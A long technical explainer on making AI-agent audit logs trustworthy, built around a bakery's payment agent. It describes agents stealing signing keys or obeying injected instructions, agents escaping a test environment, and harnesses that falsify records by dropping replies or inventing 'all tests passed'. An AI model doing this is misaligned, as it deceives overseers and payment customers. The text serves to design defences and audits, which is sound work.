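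The bakery should also check the settings. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden payment but lets it through. Without a TEE, the gateway can still sign records, but they lack hardware attestation. The June version, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, automatically ran without a TEE if it found no suitable processor. A later version does not start in that case unless the operator chooses developer mode.

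Even a perfect hardware report doesn't explain the agent's choices. Siddique acknowledges that attestation doesn't show that the rules were the right ones. If nobody wrote the 1,000-euro limit into them, the gateway will allow the payment and produce a valid record of it. If the limit is there but the gateway accepts the agent's own statement that the owner approved, it will enforce the rule on a false input. According to Channel Insider's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, TRACE also doesn't record the model's reasoning. The tool server is outside the TEE, so the bank's reply is no more reliable than before.

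The hardware can fail too. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device costing under $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can sign reports for software that never ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which an operator has if it runs its own servers. The bakery is better protected if the gateway runs at a cloud company that has no stake in the dispute. The security blog Unmitigated Risk, whose author supports the technology, reports that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale.

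### What a stolen key allows

A thief who copies the software firm's signing key in October can sign new records in the firm's name and date them to September. With access to the firm's files, the thief can also rebuild the chain. AgenTrust keeps the key in hardware partly to prevent this. But neither the thief nor the operator can change log entries or timestamp tokens that outsiders issued in September.

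A theft also gives the operator an excuse. The firm could claim that the thief signed the version of record 41 that ends in "approval: none". A receipt from before the theft would refute this. Similarly, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that after an intruder takes over a machine, records that an outside party already held remain good evidence, but nobody can trust what the machine writes afterwards. Investigators therefore need to establish when the theft happened.

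Blockchain anchoring adds another key that can be stolen, the one for the operator's account. In Agent Flight Recorder, the first hash that an account posts for a batch counts as genuine, and a later conflicting hash counts as evidence of misconduct. A thief with that key could post a false hash first, and the operator's correct hash would then count as evidence of misconduct.

The signing key should be out of the agent's reach because the agent could steal it, either on its own or by following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had escaped from a test environment, so storing the key in a separate folder on the same machine is not enough. A hardware security module, which signs with a key but never releases it, prevents anyone from copying the key, but a compromised harness can still use the module to sign a false record. The signer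 should therefore build the record from its own observations, as a gateway can, and not sign text that the agent supplies.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP, gives the signing key to the platform that governs the agent. The platform signs every statement, runs the log and accepts no outside submissions. Hood argues that this prevents the agent from forging or omitting its own records. But the log covers only an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation, so it would not include record 41.

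This arrangement also concentrates power in the platform. In Emirdag's format, the issuer is the party legally responsible for the agent, and a separate transparency service can check its statements. Hood makes the issuer and the log operator the same party. Hood acknowledges that a compromised platform could sign for agents that don't exist, refuse valid entries, backdate statements or show different logs to different people. The draft requires strong protection for the platform's key, such as hardware modules, but leaves witnesses and key replacement to a later revision. If the bakery's software firm ran the platform, the bakery would be relying on the firm both to sign the entries and to run the log.

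The draft, which expired on 27 November 2026, also contains a circular step. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, and the log must check that the two match before it accepts the document. But the platform must insert the log's receipt into the document before it computes the identifier. Inserting the receipt changes the hash, so the final identifier can't match the one in the log. Developers will have to leave the receipt out of the hashed document.

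The type of key also matters. Microsoft's gateway specification protects its message envelopes with HMAC, which relies on one secret shared by sender and receiver. This works between two programs that trust each other, but it would not work for record 41, because anyone who could check the record could also have forged it.

The bakery's most valuable key may be one the software firm never holds. If the owner approves larger payments with a key on their own phone, and the gateway refuses those payments without the owner's signature, neither the agent nor the firm can forge an approval. The phone has to display the payee and the amount before the owner signs, or the agent could get the owner to sign for the wrong payment.

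## Whether a verified record is complete and true

If the software firm takes every precaution described so far, the bakery's accountant can confirm that nobody has changed record 41 since the transparency service logged it. The accountant still can't confirm that every payment reached the log, or that the record was true when the firm's gateway wrote it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event does. Emirdag defines evidence as attesting to what the operator recorded and that nobody has altered it, not to whether the action was correct or legal. But Emirdag also requires in the same draft that evidence be complete, with detectable omissions, and relies on numbered records to achieve this.

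### Records that are false from the start

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an outsider can check the record that a harness writes about its own run. The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them built for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and in one of these the harness also computes a checksum. The other thirteen keep nothing comparable. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A second vendor's model agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the remaining framework partial credit. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, as they stood in August 2026 or earlier, and operators could add their own protections.

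*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of agent records on a four-level scale and found that only two of the approaches it surveys have tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Its top level is for signed entries, because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. However, a third party can verify only the signature this way, not whether what the entry says is true.

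Dai and colleagues showed that a record can pass verification while being incomplete or false. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it inserted a claim that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified for all 28 records because aider had computed it over whatever it wrote.

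Harnesses also lose entries when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops calls that contain an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the records were missing at least one. Nearly all of the missing calls were attempts that SWE-agent had rejected, not completed actions. An investigator would still want to know about them, particularly if an agent had kept trying to make a forbidden payment.

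### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, most of which came from real software failures. They then copied 115 of the resulting records and changed each copy once, by removing, rewriting or inventing an entry. They refined their method until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Readers then saw one version at a time and had to say whether somebody had altered it.

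| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall. Gemini caught more alterations, but it also flagged many more clean records. Even Sonnet would be of limited use to an auditor. If 100 of 1,000 records were altered, Sonnet would, at the same rates, catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 45 clean ones.

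Given the record, the same models named the underlying software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But when they had to label their evidence, they overstated how much of it was corroborated. The share each model labeled as corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that came from anything other than the agent's own words. An auditor who uses a model to read agent records may therefore get a correct and confident answer that depends mostly on the agent's own account.

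Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 records with the invented sentence about passing tests, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it cited that sentence as the agent's own report every time. A stronger model may be better at finding clumsy changes, but it can't detect an omission from the text alone if the rest of the record is consistent.

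### Comparing two accounts in both directions

Dai and colleagues then tried adding a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps a separate record of the same actions. A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so they recorded the calls and the actions from outside it. A proxy between the harness and the model copied every request and reply. A separate monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a hash-chained ledger that a public service timestamped.

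A program then split the harness's record and the ledger into small units, such as one reply or one tool output, and compared them both ways. If *R* is the set of units in the harness's record and *L* the set in the ledger, then

- *L* − *R*, the units found only in the ledger, are omissions from the record
- *R* − *L*, the units found only in the record, are inventions or rewritten entries.

Each direction of comparison misses errors that the other finds. In the aider experiment, the first comparison found all 14 missing replies, and the second found all 14 invented sentences. The first comparison also found SWE-agent's dropped calls, which the researchers had not been looking for.

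The most informative test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. Dai and colleagues fixed every comparison rule before the first run, and isolated the harness so that it could reach the model only through the proxy. They then made 66 altered records, and the comparison caught 64 of them: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing entries in 15 of these, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls.

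An auditor working with a new record format should expect more false alarms at first. A harness legitimately writes some text that never goes to the model, and the rules have to exempt it. In an earlier test on five formats, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The number of clean records flagged fell to one after the researchers read some of the records and added exemptions. They later applied the fixed rules from the 84-run test to the two remaining harnesses, where the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of 56 clean records. To count one harness's omissions correctly, they had to change how the scoring program read that harness's files.

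Dai and colleagues also checked the ledger against a copy that the operator could not edit. The model's provider had stored all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A customer like the bakery would also need the software firm or the provider to hand over such copies.

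The provider's copy covers only what passed between the harness and the model. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had the harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the provider's copy contained the same false reports. The monitor on the other side of the harness had logged each test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. These codes exposed the false reports in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. In a separate adversarial test, a model that knew the comparison rules got some fabrications past the original check, but none of its 50 later attempts got past a corrected version.

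The proxy added a median delay of only about a millisecond per call. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the record it checks, although the implementation stored 2.8 times as much.

These results come from five coding harnesses, one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes. Agents that run for days, or that affect many companies' systems, would be harder to compare. The method also assumes an honest operator, because the operator runs the sandbox and could rewrite the ledger. Without a provider's copy, the comparison can catch a faulty or dishonest harness, but not a dishonest operator.

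The bakery's bank statement is a second record of payments that the software firm doesn't control. It lists every payment from the account. If it shows a payment by the agent that isn't in the agent's records, a record is missing. An agent record of a "completed" payment is wrong if the payment isn't on the statement. The agent needs its own login or account at the bank so that the accountant can tell its payments from the owner's. The owner's approval still needs separate evidence.

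### Two histories with the same records

Better software alone would not remove the need for a second writer. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that under certain assumptions, no method of examining an operator's own records can confirm that its agent followed a policy.

The argument concerns claims of the form "every action met the policy". A rule for judging such a claim takes the records as input and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls the rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument assumes that the audited party can leave actions out of its own records but doesn't record actions that never happened. It also assumes that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records.

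Take an agent that should send emails only with permission. In history 1 it sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In history 2 it also sends email *c* without permission, and leaves *c* out of its log. Write *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the records that the auditor receives in each history, and *V* for the rule. The log contains *a* and *b* in both cases, so

*E*₁ = *E*₂, and therefore *V*(*E*₁) = *V*(*E*₂).

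The rule has to give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

Signing the log doesn't distinguish the two histories. The operator signs *a* and *b* in both, so the signatures, the hash chain and any outside checkpoint of the submitted entries are the same. Even an honest transparency service watched by many witnesses receives the same two entries either way.

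The assumption that operators never invent entries is generous, as the aider experiment illustrates, but dropping it would only make claims harder to support. The assumption about independent records matters more. The proof applies when a forbidden action could happen without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. If every email must pass through a mail gateway run by someone else, email *c* will appear in the gateway's log, and the auditor can tell the two histories apart. Zhao proves only that such a record, or something equivalent, is necessary. It may not be sufficient, for instance if the agent has another way to send email.

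The same applies to approvals. If a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, but only the audited party records the approvals, the records could look the same whether or not anyone approved, so no sound rule can return "supported" from those records alone. At the bakery, an approval signed on the owner's own phone would meet the requirement, but "approval: owner" in a record that only the firm's software wrote would not.

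### Three verdicts on one month of email

In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" that its document agent sends. The statement is too vague to check because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. Zhao replaces it with the narrower claim that in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a permission that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment, before the agent sends the email.

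The auditor has three sets of records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every delivery. The agent's settings include an approval step, but settings can't show what happened in March. The outcome depends on the individual emails:

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server recorded a person's approval three seconds before the agent sent the email. All three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. | Met the policy |
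| tx-23 | The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, and the gateway logged a delivery to a press address. The server's log is complete for the period and has no matching grant. | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account. The agent's signed log verifies but has no such entry, and the server has no matching grant. | Undecidable |

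The claim about March is contradicted by tx-23, because a single violation refutes a claim about every email. The confirmation for tx-23 does not change the verdict, since the policy requires a grant and the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. Without tx-23, the verdict would be undecidable because of the last two emails. The fourth email may be another violation, but a person could have sent it from the same account. To return "supported", the auditor would have to match every March delivery by the agent in a complete gateway log to a valid grant.

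Zhao suggests that the firm record details that would settle such cases in future, such as which program sent each email. But all three sets of records belong to the firm, even though different teams keep them, so an outsider who distrusts the firm as a whole should count them as one party's account. For the bakery, the bank is independent of the software firm, unlike the firm's own gateway.

Even perfect records leave some questions open. The grant for tx-19 doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the related example of whether a human could intervene. A plain action log shows that the action took place and whether the rules permitted it, but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it. The record has to include that information for anyone to answer the question from it.

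### Gaps in sequence numbers

Emirdag claims that a gap in the sequence numbers or an anomaly in the times is evidence of suppression, even if an attacker controls the software that captures the agent's actions. Whether this is right depends on when the missing action received its number.

Suppose the service has logged record 41, the flour payment, and record 42, the electricity bill. If somebody later removes record 41, the gap between 40 and 42 is obvious. The claim is true in this case, provided the bakery or another outsider has proof of record 42's number. Otherwise, the firm and the service could work together to renumber record 42 and close the gap.

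Now suppose that the capture software never makes a record of the flour payment. The next action, the electricity bill, becomes record 41:

| | The agent pays only the electricity bill | The agent pays for the flour and the electricity, and the software ignores the flour |
|---|---|---|
| Record 40 | An earlier payment | The same earlier payment |
| Record 41 | Electricity, EUR 310 | Electricity, EUR 310 |
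| Gap in the numbers | None | None |

These are Zhao's two histories again. All four of Emirdag's verification steps succeed in both, and so would the comparison of neighbouring hashes that those steps omit. The timestamps don't show which history happened either, because it isn't suspicious for a bookkeeping agent to make no payment at 10:32.

Under either of Emirdag's two numbering methods, the operator can omit an action without leaving a gap in the sequence. If the operator numbers the records before submission, it can leave the action unnumbered. If the transparency service assigns the numbers, an action that the operator never submits doesn't receive one. Emirdag also relies on keeping the signing key in separate hardware, but this only restricts who can sign a record, and the operator can suppress a record without signing anything.

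An auditor can detect omissions if an independent recorder numbers entries at a point that the action has to pass. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation to another agent. The recorder at each point numbers every entry on a channel as it passes. If somebody later removes entry 41, or it never reaches the auditor, the auditor can see the gap when entry 42 follows entry 40. For the bakery, a recorder outside the firm's control would number each payment instruction on its way to the bank.

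Sardianos and colleagues call this a completeness guarantee, but limit it to the channels the recorders cover. An agent with another route to the bank could still make a payment without leaving a gap in the record. They therefore want the operator to publish, before the agent starts work, a signed list of the channels it records and the known channels it doesn't. A court could then distinguish evidence the operator never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

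The design also depends on the recorder being honest. A dishonest one could let a payment through without numbering it, and the sequence would show no gap. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder from within a single organisation. An investigator can at best hope that the recorder's entries conflict with the records of another organisation, such as the bank.

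### When the operator and the transparency service collude

Emirdag requires the transparency service to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, and warns that the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and service. Even if they are separate companies, the software firm and the service could collude to replace record 41, remove it and renumber the rest, or admit a new record with a false date. Emirdag concedes that a relying party who has only that service's receipts would not detect this, and calls it the fundamental limit of any two-party evidence system.

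Receipts that the bakery has kept, a second service and outside witnesses all make it much harder to rewrite history after registration.

The second service and the witnesses don't help with a payment that the software firm never submitted, because they don't receive it either. The firm can leave a payment out without colluding with anyone. A contract that sets detailed terms for the transparency service's independence, but lets the firm alone decide which payments become records, protects the bakery against collusion but not against omitted payments, which are an easier fraud to commit.

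### What the issuer can no longer deny

Signed records can be useful even before anyone has solved completeness. Zhao's proof is about confirming that an agent always followed a policy, and refuting such a claim requires much less. A single action that clearly took place but is absent from a complete record of approvals contradicts the claim, however many other records are missing.

If the entry "approval: none" in record 41 is true, the bakery can use it alongside the bank statement and the contract, and the firm can't quietly change it in November. A false record can also be useful, because it commits the firm to a specific account that other evidence can contradict. Suppose the firm registered "approval: owner, 10:31" in September, and the owner can show that they were on a flight without internet access at that time. With an ordinary log, the firm could have waited to see what the owner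 could prove and then written an account to fit.

Signing also protects an honest firm. According to the threat model in the IETF's *RFC 9943*, nobody can "frame" an issuer that keeps control of its signing keys.

The bakery's contract could also require a receipt within five minutes of every payment and treat any payment on the bank statement that lacks a receipt as a breach. The accountant would not have to prove why the receipt was missing, but would still not know whether the owner had approved the payment. In the email example, Zhao similarly treats the lost server log as a record-keeping failure in its own right and leaves the verdict on tx-31 undecidable, because a grant missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

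## How long existing transparency systems keep entries checkable

A receipt that arrives within five minutes of a payment may have to serve as evidence five years later. Suppose the bakery and the software firm go to court over record 41 in 2031. By then they may have lost any of four things, and each loss does different damage:

- **The content** is the payment record itself. If the operator registered only a hash and nobody kept the record, the log can't give it back.
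- **The signed statement** is the operator's signed message. Without it, the bakery may still have the record but can't show that the operator's key signed it.
- **The log's data** are the entries and tree hashes that the transparency service holds. If they disappear, a saved receipt still verifies, but nobody can look for a later correction, search for payments the bakery never heard about, or repeat the service's checks.
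- **The keys and policies** are the public keys of the operator and the service, and the registration rules in force in September 2026. Without reliable copies of the keys, nobody can check either signature, even if everything else survives.

### Certificate logs close on schedule

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* divides logs by the expiry dates of the website certificates they hold. Each new log, or shard, may accept only certificates that expire within a fixed range of dates, which limits its size. A shard labelled 2025h2, for example, holds certificates that expired in the second half of 2025. Browsers reject expired certificates, so they no longer need a shard once its range has passed.

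Google Chrome then moves the shard to a state called Rejected, and its operator no longer has to run it. The same applies to Retired logs, which have usually broken the rules or failed. Google encourages operators to shut down both kinds and delete the private signing key. Deleting this key is sensible because a thief could use it to sign a false history. Later verifiers still need the public key, but Google removes Rejected logs from the lists it publishes and ships with Chrome.

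Chrome's policy doesn't require anyone to preserve the data. Google mirrors many old logs, but *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) calls this unsustainable in the long run and proposes storing them at the Internet Archive. Valsorda's tool splits a log into zip files of 2²⁴ entries, about 16.8 million. Each file also contains the final signed root, the log's description and the upper levels of the tree, so a reader can verify it without the other files. One log from 2018, with 90,785,920 entries, takes up 61.2 GiB in six files.

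The archive depends on volunteers and can miss a log. On 26 May 2026, Roos (2026) announced that the certificate company DigiCert would switch off a group of old logs nine days later. Nobody had yet archived two of them, and Valsorda calculated that copying each would take 4 million requests, or a month and a half at one request per second. The evening before the deadline, DigiCert agreed to keep those two open longer and raised its download limit. Valsorda finished copying them on 8 June.

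Size is another obstacle. When Geomys closed its own Tuscolo2025h2 log in January, the archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) offered it instead as a torrent, which people download from each other's computers. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, replied that it was unreasonable to expect a new monitor to fetch a log that way. Existing monitors had already read the log, so the change had little effect on them. The bakery would usually be in the same position as a new monitor, because few customers read a log before they have a complaint.

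In the same discussion, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team said that operators must keep a log online while Chrome lists it as usable. Chrome planned to end that status automatically a week after the shard's range closes. That is long enough for certificates, which have all expired by then, but far too short for evidence about payments.

Cost also led Let's Encrypt, a free certification authority, to shut down all its logs built to the original 2013 specification, RFC 6962. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put their annual cloud costs at close to seven figures. Each six-month shard filled 7 to 10 TB of a relational database, and a test log had already failed when it reached the database's 16 TiB limit. The plan scheduled the final shutdown for 28 February 2026, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists them among its former logs.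 Their replacements store the tree as static files called tiles, each with 256 hashes or certificates. An ordinary file server can deliver tiles, and outsiders can copy them much more easily than the old logs' data.

### How one wrong bit ended a log

A log can also fail long before its closing date. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) is a first-hand account by Ayer, whose monitor, Cert Spotter, detected a fault in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, the root that Cert Spotter computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries didn't match the root the log had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The hash of the certificate at that position wasn't in the tree, so Ayer flipped the hash's bits one at a time until a result matched.

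Andrew Ayer reported both hashes to the Certificate Transparency mailing list. In hexadecimal, the correct hash begins with B7 and the one in the tree begins with B6. The most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray.

DigiCert could not repair the Yeti2022 log. It could not find a certificate that produced the wrong hash without breaking SHA-256, and signing a second, corrected root for the same number of entries would have been equivocation. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, confirmed that the log could not recover.

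The log could still prove the inclusion of every certificate except the one at position 65,562,066. DigiCert's software had built the rest of the tree on top of the wrong hash, so the other entries still led to the signed root. Browser makers nevertheless retired the whole log because monitors could no longer reproduce its roots from its entries, and a concealed certificate would cause the same symptom.

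Websites were unaffected because each certificate came with promises (SCTs) from several logs, a backup that an agent record with a single receipt lacks. According to Ayer, Chrome and Apple required at least one SCT from a log that was still approved when the browser checked, and two to five from logs that had been approved when they issued them. After an attacker compromised a log's private key in 2020, browser makers retired the log but kept counting its older SCTs towards the second requirement, even though the attacker could have forged some.

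Such failures are fairly common. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal. In six of the fatal cases, the log issued an SCT but never added the certificate. SCITT rules this out by requiring registration before a receipt is issued. Other causes would affect agent logs too. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) reports that DigiCert lost further Yeti shards to database failures it could not reverse. Tiles don't prevent every failure either. IPng retired a tile-based shard in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data into its tree.

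An agent's operator can catch an error like Yeti's much earlier by verifying each receipt on arrival. If a bit flipped in the tree, the proof for that record would not match the signed root, and the operator could register the record again immediately. An SCT alone doesn't allow this check because it contains no inclusion proof.

### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, which many open-source projects use to sign software, has to keep signatures checkable after their certificates expire. When a developer logs in, for instance with an email account, their computer creates a new pair of keys. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. sysdesign-wiki's *Sigstore* gives the certificate's lifetime as about ten minutes. The developer signs the software and discards the private key, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

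If the bakery's operator worked this way, its certificate for record 41 might be valid from 10:30 to 10:40, and the operator might sign the record at 10:32. In 2031 the accountant would see a certificate that expired five years earlier. The signature alone doesn't show when the operator made it. If the operator had secretly kept the private key, it could write a different record in November, sign it and attach the September certificate. The accountant therefore needs evidence from an outside party that the signature existed before 10:40.

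Sigstore originally got that evidence from its transparency log, Rekor, which included a timestamp service, as Anderson describes. Rekor version 2, which Sigstore released in October 2025, no longer returns signed timestamps. Users now get a timestamp token from a separate authority, so anyone verifying later needs the public keys of both the log and that authority.

Version 2 also leaves more of the record-keeping to users. Version 1 splits its log into shards when the tree grows too large or the signing key needs replacing, but it hides the split from users, who can still find an old entry by its identifier, according to Sigstore's *Sharding*. In version 2, each shard has its own web address, and Sigstore freezes the old shard soon after opening a new one. Version 2 has no search index and doesn't store attestations, the signed claims that publishers make about software. Sigstore tells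 users to save attestations and inclusion proofs next to the software. It still distributes the public keys of inactive shards, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2*.

Version 2 of Sigstore's transparency log no longer accepts COSE messages as a separate type of entry, so an operator with SCITT statements could log only signed hashes of them. Sigstore has committed to giving a year's notice before freezing version 1, which is still the default.

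Sigstore's operators don't promise to keep entries for any fixed period. The closest they come is a notice explaining the terms of use, in which OpenSSF, the foundation that runs the public service, refers to data "intended to be stored indefinitely". The notice is mainly a warning that users can't withdraw what they submit. The terms also forbid users from submitting data about other people, which would exclude many agent records.

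The firmer commitments concern the service. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability, and its *API Stability and Deprecation Policy* offers six months' notice, on a best-effort basis, before Sigstore drops an established feature. This is much better than in the project's early days, when Sigstore's *Rekór* warned that the team would "take the log down and reset it with zero notice". But OpenSSF's talk *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) states that software signatures must remain verifiable for years or decades, and none of these commitments lasts that long.

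### A log with no closing date

The Go checksum database is meant to last indefinitely. A program built in 2036 may use a package version from 2026, and the download command will need the original hash to confirm the code hasn't changed. Since package versions don't expire, the log has no natural closing date.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that an attacker who publishes a malicious version cannot hide, delete or modify its entry. Google could try, but a saved root would expose the change. The database's survival still depends on Google's willingness to run it.

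The database also keeps very little about each package. An entry holds hashes of the code, so if every copy of a package disappears, nobody can restore it from the log. Package authors don't sign the entries, so a developer can use the database to check that everyone received the same code, but not to prove who wrote it. In the bakery's dispute, a record kept this way would lack the operator's signature, which ties record 41 to the software firm.

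### What SCITT requires a service to keep

Birkholz and colleagues place the storage and management of statements outside SCITT's scope. But auditors must be able to repeat a service's registration checks, so the service has to make available at least the signed statement, the policy that applied at the time, and any other data needed to authenticate the statement, such as certificates.

The SCITT standard sets no time limit for keeping entries checkable. Read literally, the duty lasts as long as the service does, but the standard has no rules for a service that closes or goes bankrupt. To protect confidentiality, it also lets a service's log keep only hashes. Auditors can't repeat a signature check from a hash alone, so the full statements must then be available somewhere else. If the service relies on the operator to store them, the operator can make an audit impossible by losing them.

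Receipts partly make up for this, because the bakery can still verify them with a saved key after the service has closed. If the service is still running, anyone it allows can ask for a new receipt for the same statement. The new receipt may have a different key, signing algorithm and validity period, so the bakery can replace a receipt before its cryptography becomes too weak.

The bakery should keep its old receipts when it gets new ones. A receipt obtained in 2031 shows only that record 41 is in the log in 2031. To show that the record was there in September 2026, the bakery also needs either its original receipt with a reliable time or a root that an outsider saved that month.

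Birkholz and colleagues say that a service whose receipt-signing key is stolen can roll its log back to a point before the theft, adopt a new key and issue new receipts. This is hard to reconcile with SCITT's requirement that the log be append-only.

Suppose a thief copies the service's key on 1 October, and the service notices on 10 October and rolls the log back to the end of September. Record 41 survives, but the rollback removes every statement registered in those ten days, honest or false. The operators have to register the honest ones again, and an operator embarrassed by a payment on 4 October could leave it out. The bakery may still have its receipt for that payment, but the thief could have made the same receipt with the stolen key. Witnesses that have already cosigned the longer log should refuse the shortened one.

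A service could also claim that its key was stolen as an excuse to remove entries. It would be safer to freeze the old log at the last root that outside witnesses cosigned, keep it readable, and start a new log with a new key. The service could then mark the entries from the doubtful period without deleting them.

Birkholz and colleagues also ask issuers and services to communicate clearly when their keys are compromised, but they leave revocation unspecified and define no place to publish the warning. An accountant who checks a receipt offline in 2031 could accept it without learning that a thief had the key when the service supposedly issued it.

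### What suits agent records

Each system preserves a different part of the evidence:

| System | Content | Signed statement | Log's data | Keys and policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | In the log, inside the certificate | In the log, as the certificate | Required until the shard closes, then only in voluntary archives | Chrome's lists drop closed shards, but archives can include their keys |
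| Sigstore, with Rekor version 2 | Kept by the software's publisher | Saved by users with the software | Intended to last indefinitely, with no guaranteed period | Clients receive the keys of old shards |
| Go checksum database | Kept wherever people host the package | None, since authors don't sign | Indefinite while Google runs it | The Go tools include the log's public key |
| SCITT | Kept by the issuer if it registers only a hash | Available to auditors, with no stated period | Same as for the statement | The log includes policies and trust anchors, but SCITT has no revocation method |

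Agent logs will need to be divided into shards by date because of their volume. A firm with 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day would produce 3.65 billion records a year. The 2018 certificate log takes about 720 bytes per entry in Valsorda's archive. At that size, a year of agent records would take about 2.6 TB, less than a single old Let's Encrypt shard. Storing that much in tiles is affordable, so volume is not a reason to delete the log early.

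A certificate shard can close when its last certificate expires. Payments have no expiry date, and people may dispute them for years, so payment shards need a different rule. A shard for the third quarter of 2026 should stop accepting new records soon after September and remain readable until the last likely dispute or legal retention period has ended. Storing records indefinitely, as the Go database does, would be simpler, but it works best for public hashes that nobody will need to delete.

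Customers can protect themselves by saving the proofs, as Sigstore advises, and this takes little storage. If the bakery's agent makes 20 payments a day, it will produce 36,500 records in five years. Even at 5 KB each, with signatures, receipts and timestamp tokens, they would take up about 180 MB. If the bakery also stored the relevant public keys and registration policies, it could check record 41 in 2031 even if the software firm and the transparency service had both gone out of business.

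The bakery's own archive contains only the records it has received. To find a payment record that the operator logged but never sent to the bakery, or a correction registered later, the accountant needs the service's full log. Valsorda's self-verifying files would work if they also included the registration policies, the operators' public keys and the witnesses' signatures. Because payment records are confidential, the files would have to be kept in a restricted archive instead of the Internet Archive.

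The bakery's contract should therefore require the transparency service to deposit each closed shard with an outside custodian well before shutting that shard down. Nine days' notice and a limit of one request per second would not be enough.

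## Keeping signatures and receipts verifiable for decades

Preserving every byte of a closed shard may not be enough for a custodian to convince a court in 2036. Checking the signature on record 41 will give the same result in ten years as it does today, because the check is only arithmetic. But although only the software firm could have produced that signature in September 2026, by 2036 a thief may have the firm's private key, or anyone may be able to compute it from the public key. In either case, a valid signature will no longer show who wrote the record or when.

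### Five ways a valid signature stops convincing

An expired certificate is the most common reason an old signature can no longer be verified. The bakery then needs outside proof that the signature existed before the certificate expired, as with Sigstore's ten-minute certificates. The certification authority may also stop publishing whether the certificate was revoked, so the bakery must already have saved the certificate, the certificates above it up to the root, and the authority's signed reply that the certificate was still good. It should collect that reply a day or so after the signature, because a firm that loses its key may take hours to report it.

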